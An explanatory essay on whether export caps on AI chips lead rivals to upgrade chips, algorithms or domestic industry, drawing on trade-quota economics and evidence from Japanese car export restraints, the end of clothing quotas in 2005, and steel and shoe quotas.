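# Do Volume Caps on AI Chips Push Rivals Toward Efficiency and Better Chips?

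## How a limit on quantity can change quality

A quota, or volume cap, limits how much of a good sellers may ship into a market. Governments have put quotas on cars, clothing, steel, cheese and shoes. Economists who studied these quotas noticed that when a limit applies to the number of units, the units that still arrive are often better and more expensive than before. In the best-known case, Japanese cars reached American buyers with more equipment and higher prices after Japan agreed to limit its exports in 1981.

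The same question now arises for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The United States restricts what China may buy, partly by limiting how powerful each chip may be and how many may be exported. A cap on the number of chips is meant to limit how much AI a rival can build and use. If it also leads the rival to develop better chips, more efficient algorithms or a stronger chip industry, the cap will achieve less than intended, and a government that counts only the chips will overestimate its lead. The size of this shortfall matters just as much for any law or treaty that uses computing power to gauge what an AI developer can do.

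### Why a fixed charge favours the dearer good

A quota changes behaviour only if it binds, meaning it is below what buyers would otherwise purchase. Buyers then bid against each other for the available units, and the price rises above the cost of supply. Economists call this gap the licence rent, because it goes to whoever holds the right to sell a unit. Under a voluntary export restraint, a quota that the exporting country runs under pressure from the importing one, the foreign sellers receive the rent, as *Estimating the Effects of Trade Policy* (Feenstra, 1995) explains. If the importing government auctions the licences, the money goes to its treasury instead.

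Suppose a basic machine costs $6,000 to supply, a good one costs $12,000, and both sell at cost. A quota then limits the total number of machines, counting each version as one, and a licence to ship one machine is worth $2,000. The prices rise to $8,000 and $14,000, so the good machine now costs 1.75 times as much as the basic one instead of twice as much, and buyers choosing between them become more likely to pick the good one. A tariff set as a percentage of the price doesn't have this effect. At 25 percent, the prices would be $7,500 and $15,000, and the good machine would still cost twice as much.

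The argument depends on the licence being worth the same $2,000 on both versions. *The Composition of Trade within Import-restricted Product Categories* (Falvey, 1979) explains why it would be, and *Quality Upgrading and its Welfare Cost in U.S. Steel Imports, 1969-74* (Boorstein and Feenstra, 1987) restates the explanation. Suppose a licence earned $3,000 on the good machine and $1,000 on the basic one. A seller could gain $2,000 by shipping one more good machine and one fewer basic one. As sellers did this, good machines would become more plentiful and basic ones scarcer, and the two premiums would converge.

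Falvey's result is related to an older one, the Alchian-Allen effect, named after the two economists who described it in a 1964 textbook. *Shipping the Good Apples Out*, by Borcherding and Silberberg, illustrates the effect with apples. In Seattle, a good apple costs 10 cents and a poor one 5 cents. Shipping any apple east adds 5 cents, so the prices there are 15 and 10 cents. A good apple costs as much as two poor ones in Seattle but only one and a half in the east, so easterners eat a higher share of good apples. Hummels and Skiba (2003), in *Shipping the Good Apples Out?*, tested the effect on the 1994 imports of six countries, sorted into more than 5,000 product categories. Doubling the shipping cost was associated with average export prices 80 to 141 percent higher, while higher percentage tariffs were associated with lower export prices, as the theory predicts.

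Borcherding and Silberberg show that the effect holds reliably only when the two goods are close substitutes and the buyer's real income stays the same. Higher prices make a buyer on a fixed budget poorer, so that buyer may switch to lower quality. Boorstein and Feenstra add that the mix doesn't change if buyers need the varieties in fixed proportions, as a builder might need a set number of rods for each sheet.

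The effect also depends on what the cap counts, because the premium attaches to that. The American steel agreement of 1969 counted tons, so it favoured steel that was worth more per ton. A cap on chips could count units or total computing performance. If it counts performance, and the $12,000 machine is a chip exactly twice as fast as the $6,000 one, the fast chip uses twice as much of the allowance. It therefore carries a $4,000 premium, compared with $2,000 for the slower chip. The prices become $8,000 and $16,000. The ratio is 2, as it was before the cap, so buyers have no new reason to prefer the faster chip. They do have a reason to prefer chips that are better in ways the cap doesn't count, such as a chip of the same speed with better memory.

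### How much the shift gives back

Feenstra defines import quality as the value buyers get per unit, and measures its change by comparing the rise in the average price paid with the rise in a price index for unchanged goods. If the average price rises faster than the index, buyers have moved to better goods.

Suppose buyers took 50 of each machine before the quota, and a cap of 80 leaves them with 30 basic machines and 50 good ones. The average price rises 31 percent, from $9,000 to $11,750. Licence costs raise the price of the same goods by about 21 percent, and dividing that out leaves a quality gain of between 7 and 8 percent. The number of machines falls by 20 percent, but the quality-adjusted supply falls by only about 14 percent, so the shift to better machines offsets roughly 30 percent of the cut. These quantities are invented, and the share offset depends on how readily buyers switch.

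The gain in quality has varied. Feenstra estimates that Japanese cars improved by 7 percent in the first year of the export restraint, which accounted for a third of their price rise. Over 1980 to 1985, upgrading accounted for half of the price rise. The steel agreement limited the tonnage, but not the value, of imports from Japan and the European Community. Feenstra reports that the average price of imported steel rose 15 percent between 1968 and 1969, and that nearly half of the rise came from a shift to more expensive varieties. Some of the shift reversed when the agreement broke down in 1971, and quality rose again, by about 3 percent, when the governments renewed it for 1972 and 1973. This pattern is better evidence that the quota caused the upgrading than a single rise would be. For shoes from Korea and Taiwan, which were under a quota from 1977 to 1981, upgrading accounted for only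 12 percent of the price rise.

Boorstein and Feenstra find that most of the steel upgrading came in the first year, with a slight decline afterwards, and Hummels and Skiba remark that the quality effect of quotas does not last. A change in the mix of goods therefore seems to raise quality only once, and by itself gives little reason to expect further gains while the cap stays. Redesign of the goods may go on for longer, as the figures for cars suggest. Boorstein and Feenstra also estimate that the distorted mix caused an extra loss of about 1 percent of spending on imported steel, because buyers took expensive grades that they would not have chosen at undistorted prices.

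### When sellers choose the quality

In the worked example, the two machines stayed the same and only the mix changed. Sellers can also redesign their goods, as the Japanese car makers did, and theory gives no single answer about how a limit affects quality in that case. *Tariffs vs. Quotas with Endogenous Quality* (Krishna, 1985) models a foreign monopolist that chooses the quality of its one product. The monopolist charges every buyer the same price, so when it improves the product, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to the last buyer, the one least willing to pay for the product.

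If extra memory costs the seller $2,000 per machine and the last (marginal) buyer would pay only $1,000 for it, the seller leaves it out. Suppose a quota then excludes that buyer, and the new last buyer, who values the machine more, would pay $3,000 for the memory. The seller now includes it. If the two buyers' valuations of the memory were swapped, the quota would lead the seller to remove it. If all buyers would pay the same amount for quality, the quota would not change it. In Krishna's terms, a quota raises quality when the marginal buyer values an improvement less than the average buyer does, and lowers it when the marginal buyer values it more.

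Upgrading seems more likely for AI chips, since the large developers who would outbid everyone else also care most about speed. But a customer locked into an older system might pay a very high price for a compatible part and nothing for a faster one.

Krishna also discusses an earlier family of models, in which buyers care only about the services a good yields, such as the hours of light from a bulb. Computing is similar, since buyers want calculations rather than chips. Without a quota, the seller picks the design with the lowest cost per unit of service, and a slightly better design would add almost nothing to that cost. Under a cap on units, a better design lets the seller supply more service within the same allowance, so quality rises whatever the buyers' tastes. Krishna (1985), in *Protection and the Product Line*, finds that when a monopolist sells a range of versions, quotas raise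 average quality, while the effect of tariffs is ambiguous.

The results vary more when a foreign seller competes with a home firm. Das and Donnenfeld analysed this case in 1989, assuming that both firms set quality and output at the same time. They found that a cap always leads the foreign firm to improve its product. The home firm also improves its product if the foreign firm's is the better of the two, but lowers its quality if the foreign firm's is the worse.

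*Quantity Restrictions and Endogenous Quality Choice* (Herguera, Kujal and Petrakis, 1994) changes the timing so that firms invest in quality before they compete on output, which is closer to how chips are designed and sold. With this timing, the capped firm always lowers its quality. Higher quality helps a firm take customers from its rival, so a firm that isn't allowed to sell more has less reason to invest in it.

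The home firm's response in that model matters most for chips, and it depends on how tight the cap is. When the foreign firm is the quality leader and the cap equals its free-market sales, the home firm also lowers its quality, by about 16 percent. According to the model's formula, the home firm raises its quality instead once the cap is about 11 percent below free-market sales. At the tightest cap the paper considers, which cuts the leader's sales by 44 percent, the home firm's quality is 55 percent higher than in the free market, because the cap brings it more customers and the extra revenue justifies a better design. The ratio of the leader's quality to the home firm's falls from 2.8 to 1.35.

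About half or more of that convergence should be discounted, because it comes partly from the leader spending less on quality, and the leader in this model sells in only one market. A chipmaker with customers worldwide would not design worse chips because one country's purchases are capped.

*Enforcing Domestic Quality Dominance through Quotas*, by Boccard and Wauthy (2005), goes further, using a model where firms compete on price. In a free market, either firm could end up as the quality leader. If the quota limits the foreign firm to less than about 48 percent of potential buyers, the home firm always leads. Matching a rival's best product would normally start a ruinous price war, but the quota keeps the foreign firm from flooding the market, so the home firm can threaten to match it. The result assumes that quality costs nothing and that either firm can simply choose the best product there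 is. For a country whose engineers cannot yet make the best chip, the model describes an incentive but not the ability to act on it. Krishna's 1990 survey of the field, *Export Restraints With Imperfect Competition*, describes a wide variety of models that "often yield different results".

### What quality means for AI computing

For a car, quality is size, power and equipment. For AI computing it has several parts, and they do not move together.

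Speed is the number of calculations a chip performs per second. American export rules measure it as total processing performance, or TPP. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can move data to and from its memory, and it often limits how fast a trained model runs. A language model has to read through its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for each piece of a word it writes. If the parameters fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 1,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can write about ten pieces a second for a single user, however fast it calculates. Links between chips matter most in training, because developers spread a large model over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips idle much of the time.

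Developers can also improve their algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of AI capability, and effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who halves the computation needed for a task therefore doubles its effective compute without buying anything. The amount of computation is itself the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed actually used, times the running time. A cap on units limits only the number of chips, and only those exported under licence.

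### Three responses that "upgrading" blurs

People who say that a chip cap will cause upgrading may mean that the seller ships better chips, that the buyer uses each chip better, or that the buyer's country makes its own chips. Boorstein and Feenstra's model of the steel market helps separate these meanings. They write a country's output as y = f[g(x), z], where x is the list of imported varieties, g is how the country's industry turns them into something useful, and z is everything else, including steel made at home. Shipping better units changes the mix inside x, using each unit better changes g, and producing more at home changes z.

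Falvey, Krishna and most of those who followed them study x. Their models hold g fixed, since steel users in 1969 were not expected to respond to a trade agreement by getting twice as much out of each ton. Models with a home competitor do consider home production, but mostly to study profits and consumer welfare in the importing country. The worry about AI rivals is chiefly that scarcity will teach Chinese developers to do more with each chip (g) and build up Chinese chipmakers (z). The empirical work on quotas relies on average prices of steel and shoes, so it gives little direct guidance on either.

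The licence rent connects the limit on quantity to quality. In the worked example, the cap raises the price of the basic machine from $6,000 to $8,000. An engineer who finds a way to do without one machine now saves a third more than before. Directed technical change, the theory that scarcity and prices steer what inventors try to economise on, starts from this incentive. A home producer who can make an equal machine for $7,500 would have lost money on every sale in the free market, but now earns $500 on each. How strongly and quickly engineers and factories respond to these incentives is an empirical question. The cap also works against efficiency, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips.

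The government that sets the cap can also monitor and control some of these responses better than others. Because it licenses the shipments, it knows which models were exported and can tighten the limit if the mix shifts toward better chips. Licensing gives it no similar view of, or control over, a developer's algorithms or a rival's domestic factories.

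## Japanese cars under the 1981 export restraint

Much of the evidence that a volume cap raises quality comes from Japan's April 1981 limit on its car exports to the United States. Oil prices had more than doubled after the Iranian revolution of 1979, and American buyers were switching to small cars, which Japanese firms could build more cheaply than Detroit. *The Effects of U.S. Trade Protection for Autos and Steel* (Crandall 1987) reports that Japan's share of American car sales rose from 16.6 percent in 1979 to 21.2 percent in 1980. The share rose mostly because the market shrank. Total sales fell from 10.6 million to 9.0 million, while sales of Japanese cars rose only from about 1.8 million to 1.9 million.

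Chrysler was close to bankruptcy, and the American carmakers and their union wanted protection. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty then governing world trade, prohibited a tariff or quota aimed at one country, so the Reagan administration pressed Tokyo to limit car exports itself. Kim (1996), in *U.S. Strategic Trade Policy and Japanese Automobiles*, argues that Japan preferred limiting its own exports to risking American retaliation, and that its carmakers were not necessarily unhappy, since they could still make a profit.

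The cap was 1.68 million cars a year for the first three years, 1.85 million from April 1984 and 2.3 million from April 1985. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry divided the total among the firms. Every car counted equally toward the cap, whatever its price, so a firm that had used up its allocation could earn more from exports only by getting more for each car. Cars built in the United States, such as Hondas from Ohio, did not count. Compact trucks were also outside the cap but were subject to a 25 percent tariff.

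### Splitting a price rise in two

The average Japanese car in the American market cost $5,175 in 1980 and $8,153 in 1985. In three papers, Robert Feenstra studied how much of that increase paid for better cars. Feenstra (1984) covered the first year of the cap, and *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra 1988) extended the work to 1979–85. *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* (Feenstra 1993) revised the figures and examined what the improvements were worth to buyers.

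These findings rest on a hedonic regression, which estimates how much each of a car's features adds to its price. Feenstra's data covered the weight, width, height, horsepower and transmission of the base version of every Japanese model, and whether power steering and air conditioning were standard. The estimates imply that ten extra horsepower added about 7 percent to a car's price before any quota premium. Feenstra then valued each year's features at these fixed rates to build a quality index. It rose by about 25 percent between 1980 and 1985, while the price index rose by 49 percent, so upgrading accounts for half of the price rise. A car with unchanged features became 18 percent more expensive.

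Kim, using a similar method, found that the adjusted price of Japanese cars fell steadily from 1981 to 1994, and concluded that the price rise came mostly from upgrading. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kim uses real prices and Feenstra uses current dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 30 percent between 1980 and 1985, so an 18 percent increase was a fall in real terms.

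That leaves the question of how much the cap itself added. Feenstra's equation has the form

price = s + exp(a + b × features),

where s is the licence premium, the same number of dollars on every car, and a captures everything else that raises all prices by the same percentage in a given year, such as wages or the exchange rate. Both terms push up the price of every car, and with about 25 models a year the regression can hardly tell them apart.

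Feenstra used Japanese trucks to estimate how much car prices would have changed without the cap. The trucks had much the same costs as the cars but were subject to a tariff instead of a cap, so he used the change in their prices, with the tariff removed, as the estimate. The method assumes that underlying car and truck prices moved by the same percentage each year, and the data for 1980–84 did not contradict this. The rest of the rise in car prices was the premium, which was $434 in 1981, $707 in 1982, $1,085 in 1983, $1,096 in 1984 and $256 in 1985. The 1981 and 1985 estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

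Japanese trucks, which faced a percentage tariff, also provide a test of the theory, under which such a tariff causes no upgrading. Feenstra found substantial upgrading in cars but an ambiguous change in trucks.

Roughly five-sixths of the improvement came from firms adding features to models they already sold, and the rest came from buyers moving to better models. The average quality of the cars sold, which reflects both changes, rose by 31 percent, while the quality index measures only improvements within each model. The index rose by 7.4, 5.0, 4.1, 3.4 and 3.7 percent in successive years, whereas steel, where only the mix could shift, upgraded mostly in the first year.

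### What the better cars were worth to buyers

Feenstra put the welfare cost of the cap at more than $1,000 per imported car in 1983 and 1984, about the size of the premium. Japanese firms collected that premium, whereas a tariff would have sent the money to the US Treasury. At $1,096 per car on 1.85 million cars, the premium comes to about $2 billion a year.

The 1993 paper adds a second loss, from the upgrading itself. Suppose a car costs $6,000 to supply and carries a $1,000 premium, so it sells for $7,000. A feature that raises the supply cost by 10 percent, or $600, raises the selling price by only 8.6 percent. Sellers will therefore add the feature if it makes the car at least 8.6 percent more useful, whereas without the cap it would have to make the car 10 percent more useful. Buyers value these extra features at about 86 percent of what prices before the cap implied. Feenstra's figure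 for 1984 is also 86 percent, and across the period it is around 90 percent.

Feenstra estimates that the wasted part, which buyers paid for and nobody gained, was 18 percent of the value of the upgrading in 1981 and 23 to 35 percent in later years. In 1985 it came to $501 per car, on upgrading worth $1,608. These estimates are probably too high because they assume that each model would have kept its 1980 features under free trade. Any improvement that Japanese firms would have made anyway counts as an effect of the cap. The loss per car was highest in 1985, although the premium had almost vanished by then.

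### When the cap was binding

The licence premium can change quality only while a cap binds, and economists disagree about when this one did. Shipments ran at or very near the limit from 1981 to 1986, but Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, in *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, doubt that this proves the cap was binding. America was in recession in the early 1980s and interest rates were very high, so Japan might not have sold more cars without the cap. Firms also had reasons to ship cars they could not yet sell. They could store them for a better year, and they wanted to protect their future allocations, which the ministry based loosely on market share.

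Berry and colleagues therefore estimated the tax per Japanese car that would have produced the prices buyers paid. The lecture slides *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization* (Rysman 2009) reproduce their results. Crandall used a simpler method, fitting Japanese car prices from 1976 to 1980 to Japanese wages, interest rates, steel prices and the yen, then measuring how far later prices exceeded the predicted ones. The table below gives Feenstra's estimates in the first two columns, Crandall's in the third and those of Berry and colleagues in the fourth.

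| Year | Rise in quality index | Licence premium | Price above prediction | Implicit tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 7.4% | $434 | $291 | –$85 |
| 1982 | 5.0% | $707 | $352 | –$22 |
| 1983 | 4.1% | $1,085 | $1,703 | $1 |
| 1984 | 3.4% | $1,096 | $2,391 | $403 |
| 1985 | 3.7% | $256 | – | $361 |
| 1986 | – | – | – | $675 |
| 1987 | – | – | – | $1,558 |

The gap Crandall estimates for 1984 is more than twice Feenstra's premium. Crandall attributes the difference between his estimate and earlier ones mainly to the strong dollar, which should have made Japanese cars much cheaper in America.

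The implicit taxes for 1981 to 1985 are all statistically indistinguishable from zero. The large ones come later, and they are hard to accept as effects of the cap because Japan was by then shipping fewer cars than the cap allowed. The shortfall was 129,000 cars in the year from April 1987 and had reached 594,000 by 1990. The dollar also lost about half its value against the yen between 1985 and 1988, which raised the dollar cost of everything made in Japan. In Berry and colleagues' model, exchange rates have almost no effect on car costs, a result they call somewhat surprising, so the estimated taxes may include price increases caused by the yen.

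Aizcorbe (2007), in *Japanese exchange rates, export restraints, and auto prices in the 1980s*, used changes in the yen to test whether the cap was binding. When a cap binds, the number of Japanese cars is fixed and their price depends on demand, so a stronger yen reduces the makers' profits without changing American prices. When the cap isn't binding, a stronger yen raises the price of Japanese cars and lets American makers charge more too. Aizcorbe tracked the prices of 61 American-built models. After 1986, the yen had a positive effect on the prices of 43 models, and the effect was statistically significant for 27, so the cap was no longer binding. The results for the earlier years are inconclusive. Few models' prices responded detectably to the yen, as a binding cap implies, but few responded to changes in the cap either.

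*Product Differentiation and Oligopoly in International Markets* (Goldberg, 1995) simulates the restraint using a model of the American car market built from household survey data. According to Aizcorbe, Goldberg's related 1994 article also suggests that the cap was binding early in the 1980s but not later. Crandall wrote in 1987 that the yen's rise, a stagnant market and new Japanese factories in America had made the restraint "largely irrelevant".

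The evidence that the cap was binding is strongest for 1983 and 1984, when both Feenstra and Crandall find large effects, and weak after 1986. Quality rose fastest in 1981 and 1982, but whether the cap was binding in those years is still disputed, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to the cap.

### How much would have happened anyway

Feenstra's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the quality gain the cap caused. The premium barely changed in 1984 and collapsed in 1985. Under the theory, firms had no reason to upgrade further in those years, yet quality rose by about 3.5 percent in each. If that was the normal pace of improvement for Japanese cars, it explains about 19 points of the 25-point gain, and the cap explains only about a quarter of the total. But in 1980, the last year before the cap, quality rose by just 1.3 percent. If that was the normal pace, the cap's share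 is about 70 percent. Both baselines are uncertain. The 1980 figure covers only one year, and since new models take years to develop, the gains of 1984 and 1985 may reflect decisions firms made under a tight cap.

Japanese carmakers faced different limits in Europe. Britain negotiated a restraint on Japanese cars in 1976, and most of the European Community followed. *Effects of European VERs on Japanese Autos* (De Melo and Messerlin 1988) found that Japanese firms upgraded the cars they sold in France between 1981 and 1983, although the French limit did not strictly bind until 1984. The article version, *Price, Quality and Welfare Effects of European VERs on Japanese Autos*, reports the same for Germany, where the limit did not bind before 1985.

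Japanese cars also improved in markets without a binding cap, which supports the view that much of the upgrading of those sold in America was ordinary product development. The evidence isn't conclusive, because firms that redesigned their cars for the capped American market may have sold the same designs in Europe.

The French limit was also easier to get around. When Japanese cars became scarce, French buyers turned to Italian and German ones. Crandall saw no large diversion of European cars to America, because Europe had no ready substitute for the small Japanese car. De Melo and Messerlin estimate that in 1984 and 1985 the French quota raised car prices by about 9 percent, cost consumers about 320 million francs and saved about 300 jobs, or more than a million francs a job. Verboven (1996), in *International price discrimination in the European car market*, also finds binding quotas on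 Japanese cars in France and Italy.

If a cap raises quality, removing it should lower quality again. *Liberalization, quality and welfare* (Turrini, 1999) simulated the end of Italy's restraint on Japanese cars and found that the drop in their quality would cancel a large part of consumers' gain from having more of them. The simulation does not show what actually happened.

### Detroit's response

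As home producers, American carmakers were in the same position as Chinese chipmakers under a cap on imported chips. The model by Herguera and colleagues predicts that a home firm protected by a tight import cap will improve its product, but American carmakers mostly raised prices. Crandall estimates that the restraint added $750 to $1,000 to the price of an American car in 1984 and 1985, and brought the industry an extra $6 billion to $8 billion in cash. Labour productivity grew quickly after 1980, but Crandall attributes this to the recovery in sales and finds no effect of the quota after adjusting for how fully the factories were running.

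Crandall compared repair records from *Consumer Reports* and found that Ford and Chrysler closed about 20 percent of their reliability gap with Japanese cars between 1981 and 1985, while General Motors made no significant progress. Investment rose sharply in 1984 and 1985, too late for Crandall to see its results. Protection gave these firms money and time but produced only modest quality gains within five years. However, they were established firms in a concentrated market where raising prices was easy, and a government that pushes its chipmakers to catch up may see larger gains.

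### Luxury brands and American factories

In the later 1980s Honda launched Acura, Toyota launched Lexus and Nissan launched Infiniti. Kim reports that Lexus, which arrived in 1989, was outselling Mercedes-Benz in America within two years. None of these studies tests whether the cap caused the launches, though people often describe them as the last stage of the upgrading it began. The timing is evidence against that account, because by 1989 Japan was shipping hundreds of thousands fewer cars than the limit allowed and export licences were not scarce. The firms may have made the decision earlier, while the cap was tight. Rising incomes, the firms' experience with smaller cars and the loss of their cost advantage as the yen rose could each explain the move upmarket.

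Japanese factories in the United States are a stronger case. Crandall lists seven assembly plants that were operating, under construction or planned there by 1987, with a combined capacity of 1.65 million cars a year. Only Honda's in Ohio was under way before the restraint. He judges that the cap brought several of them forward by two to four years, but gives no calculation for that figure. *Carwars* (Levinsohn, 1997) also credits the restraint with the influx of investment.

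The rival explanation is again the yen, which strengthened from about 236 to the dollar in 1985 to about 100 in 1994 and made American production cheap by comparison. That could explain the four plants that opened between 1987 and 1989, but not the Toyota–General Motors plant in California, which opened in 1984, or Nissan's in Tennessee, which Crandall dates to 1985. The dollar was then near its peak, so on cost alone Japanese firms should have preferred to export. Those two plants are the best evidence that the cap, or fear of tighter limits, moved production to the United States.

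American Compass, a think tank that favours industrial policy, goes much further in a case study that credits the quota with eight assembly plants, more than 300 other production sites and over 100,000 jobs within a decade. It counts every Japanese investment of the 1980s as a result of the cap, including the Honda plant that came before it and the plants that followed the yen's rise. Crandall's claim that the cap sped up investment is easier to defend than the claim that the cap created it.

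Factories inside the market also weaken the cap. Each car built in Ohio or Tennessee goes to a buyer who would otherwise have bid for an import, so the licence premium falls, which reduces the incentive to upgrade imports. De Melo and Tarr (1995), in *VERs Under Imperfect Competition and Foreign Direct Investment*, simulated the American restraint and estimated that it cost more than $200,000 per job protected. In their model, foreign factories reduce that cost only if the premium is free to fall as supply grows. By 1990 the new plants supplied nearly 10 percent of the cars and light trucks sold in America, and Japanese makers' total share had grown to more than 25 percent.

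## Clothing quotas and their removal in 2005

Clothing is a better test than cars of whether quality drops when a quota is lifted, because Japan's limit on car exports had stopped holding them back years before Japan dropped it. On 1 January 2005, a date they had agreed to ten years earlier, the United States, the European Union and Canada abolished their last quotas on clothing and textiles. China's exports of the affected goods more than doubled within a year.

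### The Multifibre Arrangement

These quotas were part of the Multifibre Arrangement, which grew out of American limits on Japanese textiles in the 1950s and later restricted clothing and textile exports from developing countries to rich ones. Each pair of importing and exporting countries negotiated its own limits. The limits were set in physical quantities for each category of goods so, as with Japanese cars, an expensive shirt used up no more of the quota than a cheap one.

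A trade agreement obliged importers to end the quotas in four steps between 1995 and 2005. Each importer chose in 1995 which goods to free first, so market conditions in 2005 cannot have influenced the choice. Most left the goods their own producers cared about until the last step, which covered 49 percent of 1990 import volumes, so the quotas that ended in 2005 were probably the tightest. China became eligible for quota removal only when it joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001.

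*Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform* (Khandelwal, Schott and Wei, 2013) shows how much the quotas had restricted trade. Chinese exports under quota grew by an average of 17 percent a year from 2000 to 2004. When the quotas ended in 2005, those exports grew by 119 percent, from $8.9 billion to $19.6 billion, while exports to markets without quotas grew by 29 percent. The number of Chinese firms exporting the quota goods nearly doubled.

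When a quota ends, the fixed licence charge disappears, and more expensive goods lose the relative price advantage it gave them. Suppose a plain shirt costs $4 to supply and a fine one $10, and a licence had added $2 to each. Prices drop from $6 and $12 to $4 and $10, and buyers move towards plain shirts. If plain shirts go from 50% to 70% of sales, the average price falls from $9 to $5.80. The licence's removal accounts for $2 of that drop. The other $1.20 comes from the shift towards plain shirts, which lowers average quality even though neither shirt has changed.

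### Chinese prices after the quotas

Harrigan and Barrows (2009), in *Testing the theory of trade policy*, compared American import prices before and after the quotas ended, in categories that had tight quotas and in categories that did not. In the categories with tight quotas, Chinese prices fell by 38 percent in 2005, and other exporters' prices fell less. Prices in the other categories changed little, whichever country the goods came from. Bernhofen, Upward and Wang (2017), in *Quantity Restrictions and Price Adjustment of Chinese Textile Exports to the U.S.*, cite the same result as 32 percent. The two figures agree if the 38 is a change in logarithms, since a fall of 0.38 in the logarithm of a price is a 32 percent fall in the price.

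Harrigan and Barrows also found substantial quality downgrading in the Chinese goods that quotas had constrained, and they estimated that the whole system cost American consumers $63 per household a year. Like the test for steel, their test measures quality by whether buyers move from expensive categories of clothing to cheap ones. It therefore detects the shift that the theory predicts, but if a factory put thinner cloth into the same kind of shirt, the test would record the change as a price cut.

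### Worse clothes or better factories

A lower price can also mean that a more efficient factory is making the same shirt. Suppose two factories make identical shirts, one for $4 and the other for $7, and the government gives the export licence to the $7 factory. When licences are removed, the $4 factory starts exporting and the price drops, but the quality stays the same.

Khandelwal and colleagues had reason to suspect this had happened in China. The government officially allocated licences according to how well each firm had used its quota the year before. In the 1980s it also used them to reward political allies, including firms run by people affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, and it gave those firms more after the army backed the state in the Tiananmen crisis of 1989. Trading licences was illegal, and although a black market existed, an inefficient exporter could not easily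 sell its licence to a more efficient firm.

Their benchmark is a model in which the government auctions the licences, so only efficient firms can afford them. The fee is the same on every garment, so it is proportionally largest for the firms with the lowest prices, and those firms should gain most when it is removed. The model predicts that the most efficient established exporters grow fastest after 2005, that newcomers are less efficient and charge more, and that established firms account for the whole fall in prices.

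To test this, they compared each product with itself in different markets. Men's cotton pyjamas, for instance, faced a quota in the United States and Canada but not in the European Union. A change in Chinese factories or cotton costs would affect all three markets, while the end of the quota would affect only two. Across 359 such products, the results were the reverse of the model's predictions. Relative to the quota-free markets, established exporters lost 12 points of market share to newcomers, and prices fell by about 19 percent. State-owned firms bore most of the loss in market share. The entry and exit of firms accounted for 58 percent of the fall in prices, price cuts by established firms for only 18 percent, and lost sales by expensive established firms for the rest.

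Newcomers with low prices might have sold worse clothes, so Khandelwal and colleagues estimated quality from sales. If two firms charge the same price, they infer that the one selling more has better goods. Adjusted for quality, prices still fell by about 15 percent, so lower quality explains roughly a fifth of the original fall, and most of their estimates of the quality decline are not statistically significant. They add that clothing has little room to vary in quality compared with other goods. The effect on quality could be larger for chips, where the best and worst models differ far more.

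They also simulated how much the licensing system had lowered exporters' productivity. They chose how weakly a firm's chance of a licence depended on its efficiency so that the simulation matched the role of entry and exit in the data. In that simulation the average productivity of exporters is 1.51 under political allocation, 3.43 if the government auctions the same quota, and 4.21 with no quota. Replacing political allocation with an auction therefore accounts for 71 percent of the gain from removing the quota. The absolute numbers depend heavily on the model. A simpler calculation from market shares, using survey data on the productivity of state and private firms, implies that an auction would have raised productivity by about 15 percent.

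Some of the factories that seemed to start exporting in 2005 may already have been making clothes for export as illegal subcontractors to licence holders, and only then appeared in customs records under their own names. Khandelwal and colleagues calculate that even if they had overstated entry threefold, bad allocation of licences would still explain most of the productivity gain, although the gain itself would be much smaller.

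### Following individual exporters

Bernhofen and colleagues used Chinese customs records of shipments to the United States from 2000 to 2006. They left out trading companies, which ship other firms' goods, so their results are less exposed to the paperwork problem. They treated a quota as binding if exporters had used at least 90 percent of it, and compared 98 products with binding quotas against 374 with loose quotas or none. Prices of the products with binding quotas fell by 25 percent relative to the others in 2005. Other comparisons gave figures from 18 to 36 percent, the largest from comparing American prices with those of the same goods sold to Japan.

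Limiting the comparison to the same firm selling the same product shrank the estimated fall to about 14 percent, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. New firms and new products therefore explain roughly half of the fall. Two studies using different methods found that much of the change came from shifts in which firms exported and what they sold, more than from exporters repricing their old goods.

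They disagree about quality. Bernhofen and colleagues reason that a standardised product cannot get worse, so a fall in its price must come from thinner profit margins, while the price of a varied product can also fall because its quality does. They used the spread of prices in 2004 to tell the two kinds apart. The working-paper version, Bernhofen, Upward and Wang (2016), gives estimates that imply price falls of about 15 percent for standardised products and 34 percent for varied ones, and treats the difference as a lower bound on the quality effect. That is too confident, because products with widely spread prices are probably also the ones whose makers differ most in efficiency, so letting efficient firms in would cut those prices more even if quality never changed. Bernhofen and colleagues concede in the published version that they cannot rule this out.

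Bernhofen and colleagues object in turn that Khandelwal and colleagues' quality measure depends on assumptions about demand. It uses a single figure for how readily buyers switch between suppliers, whatever the type of clothing. By Bernhofen and colleagues' own reasoning, quality would account for a little over two-fifths of the average price fall, compared with about a fifth in Khandelwal and colleagues' estimate. Both figures imply that the quota had raised average quality, as the theory predicts, but that most of the extra price had paid for licences and inefficient factories.

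### Steel and shoes

Older studies of quotas in force also find modest upgrading. Boorstein and Feenstra calculate that the average price of imported steel rose 53 percent over the five years from 1969, and that better varieties account for 7.4 percentage points of that rise. Between 1975 and 1978, when few limits remained, quality fell 1.4 percent. American officials noticed the upgrading and wrote later steel quotas for much narrower categories, which leaves exporters less room to change the mix. Boorstein found less upgrading under those quotas, but still some.

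For shoes, studies disagree even on the direction of the change in quality. The 12 percent estimate for Korean and Taiwanese shoes comes from *Measuring quality change in quota-constrained import markets* (Aw and Roberts, 1986), which found upgrading in most of the restricted categories. *Price and Quality Effects of VERs* (de Melo and Winters, 1989) repeated the analysis with Korean export records, which also cover sales to other countries. Prices of Korean shoes sold to America rose by about 13 percent a year under the agreement and 5 percent a year outside it, so the cap was binding. But the study's quality index was the same in 1981 as in 1977, and then rose by more than a third in the five years after the agreement ended.

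One reason for the conflict is that American customs codes sort shoes partly by price. If a quota raises the price of an unchanged shoe enough, the shoe moves into a more expensive category and appears to be of higher quality. Aw and Roberts answered that their price bands were broad, which limits the problem. The Korean records are less detailed, and the agreement exempted rubber shoes, so some of the apparent loss of quality may come from exporters switching to cheap shoes that the cap did not count.

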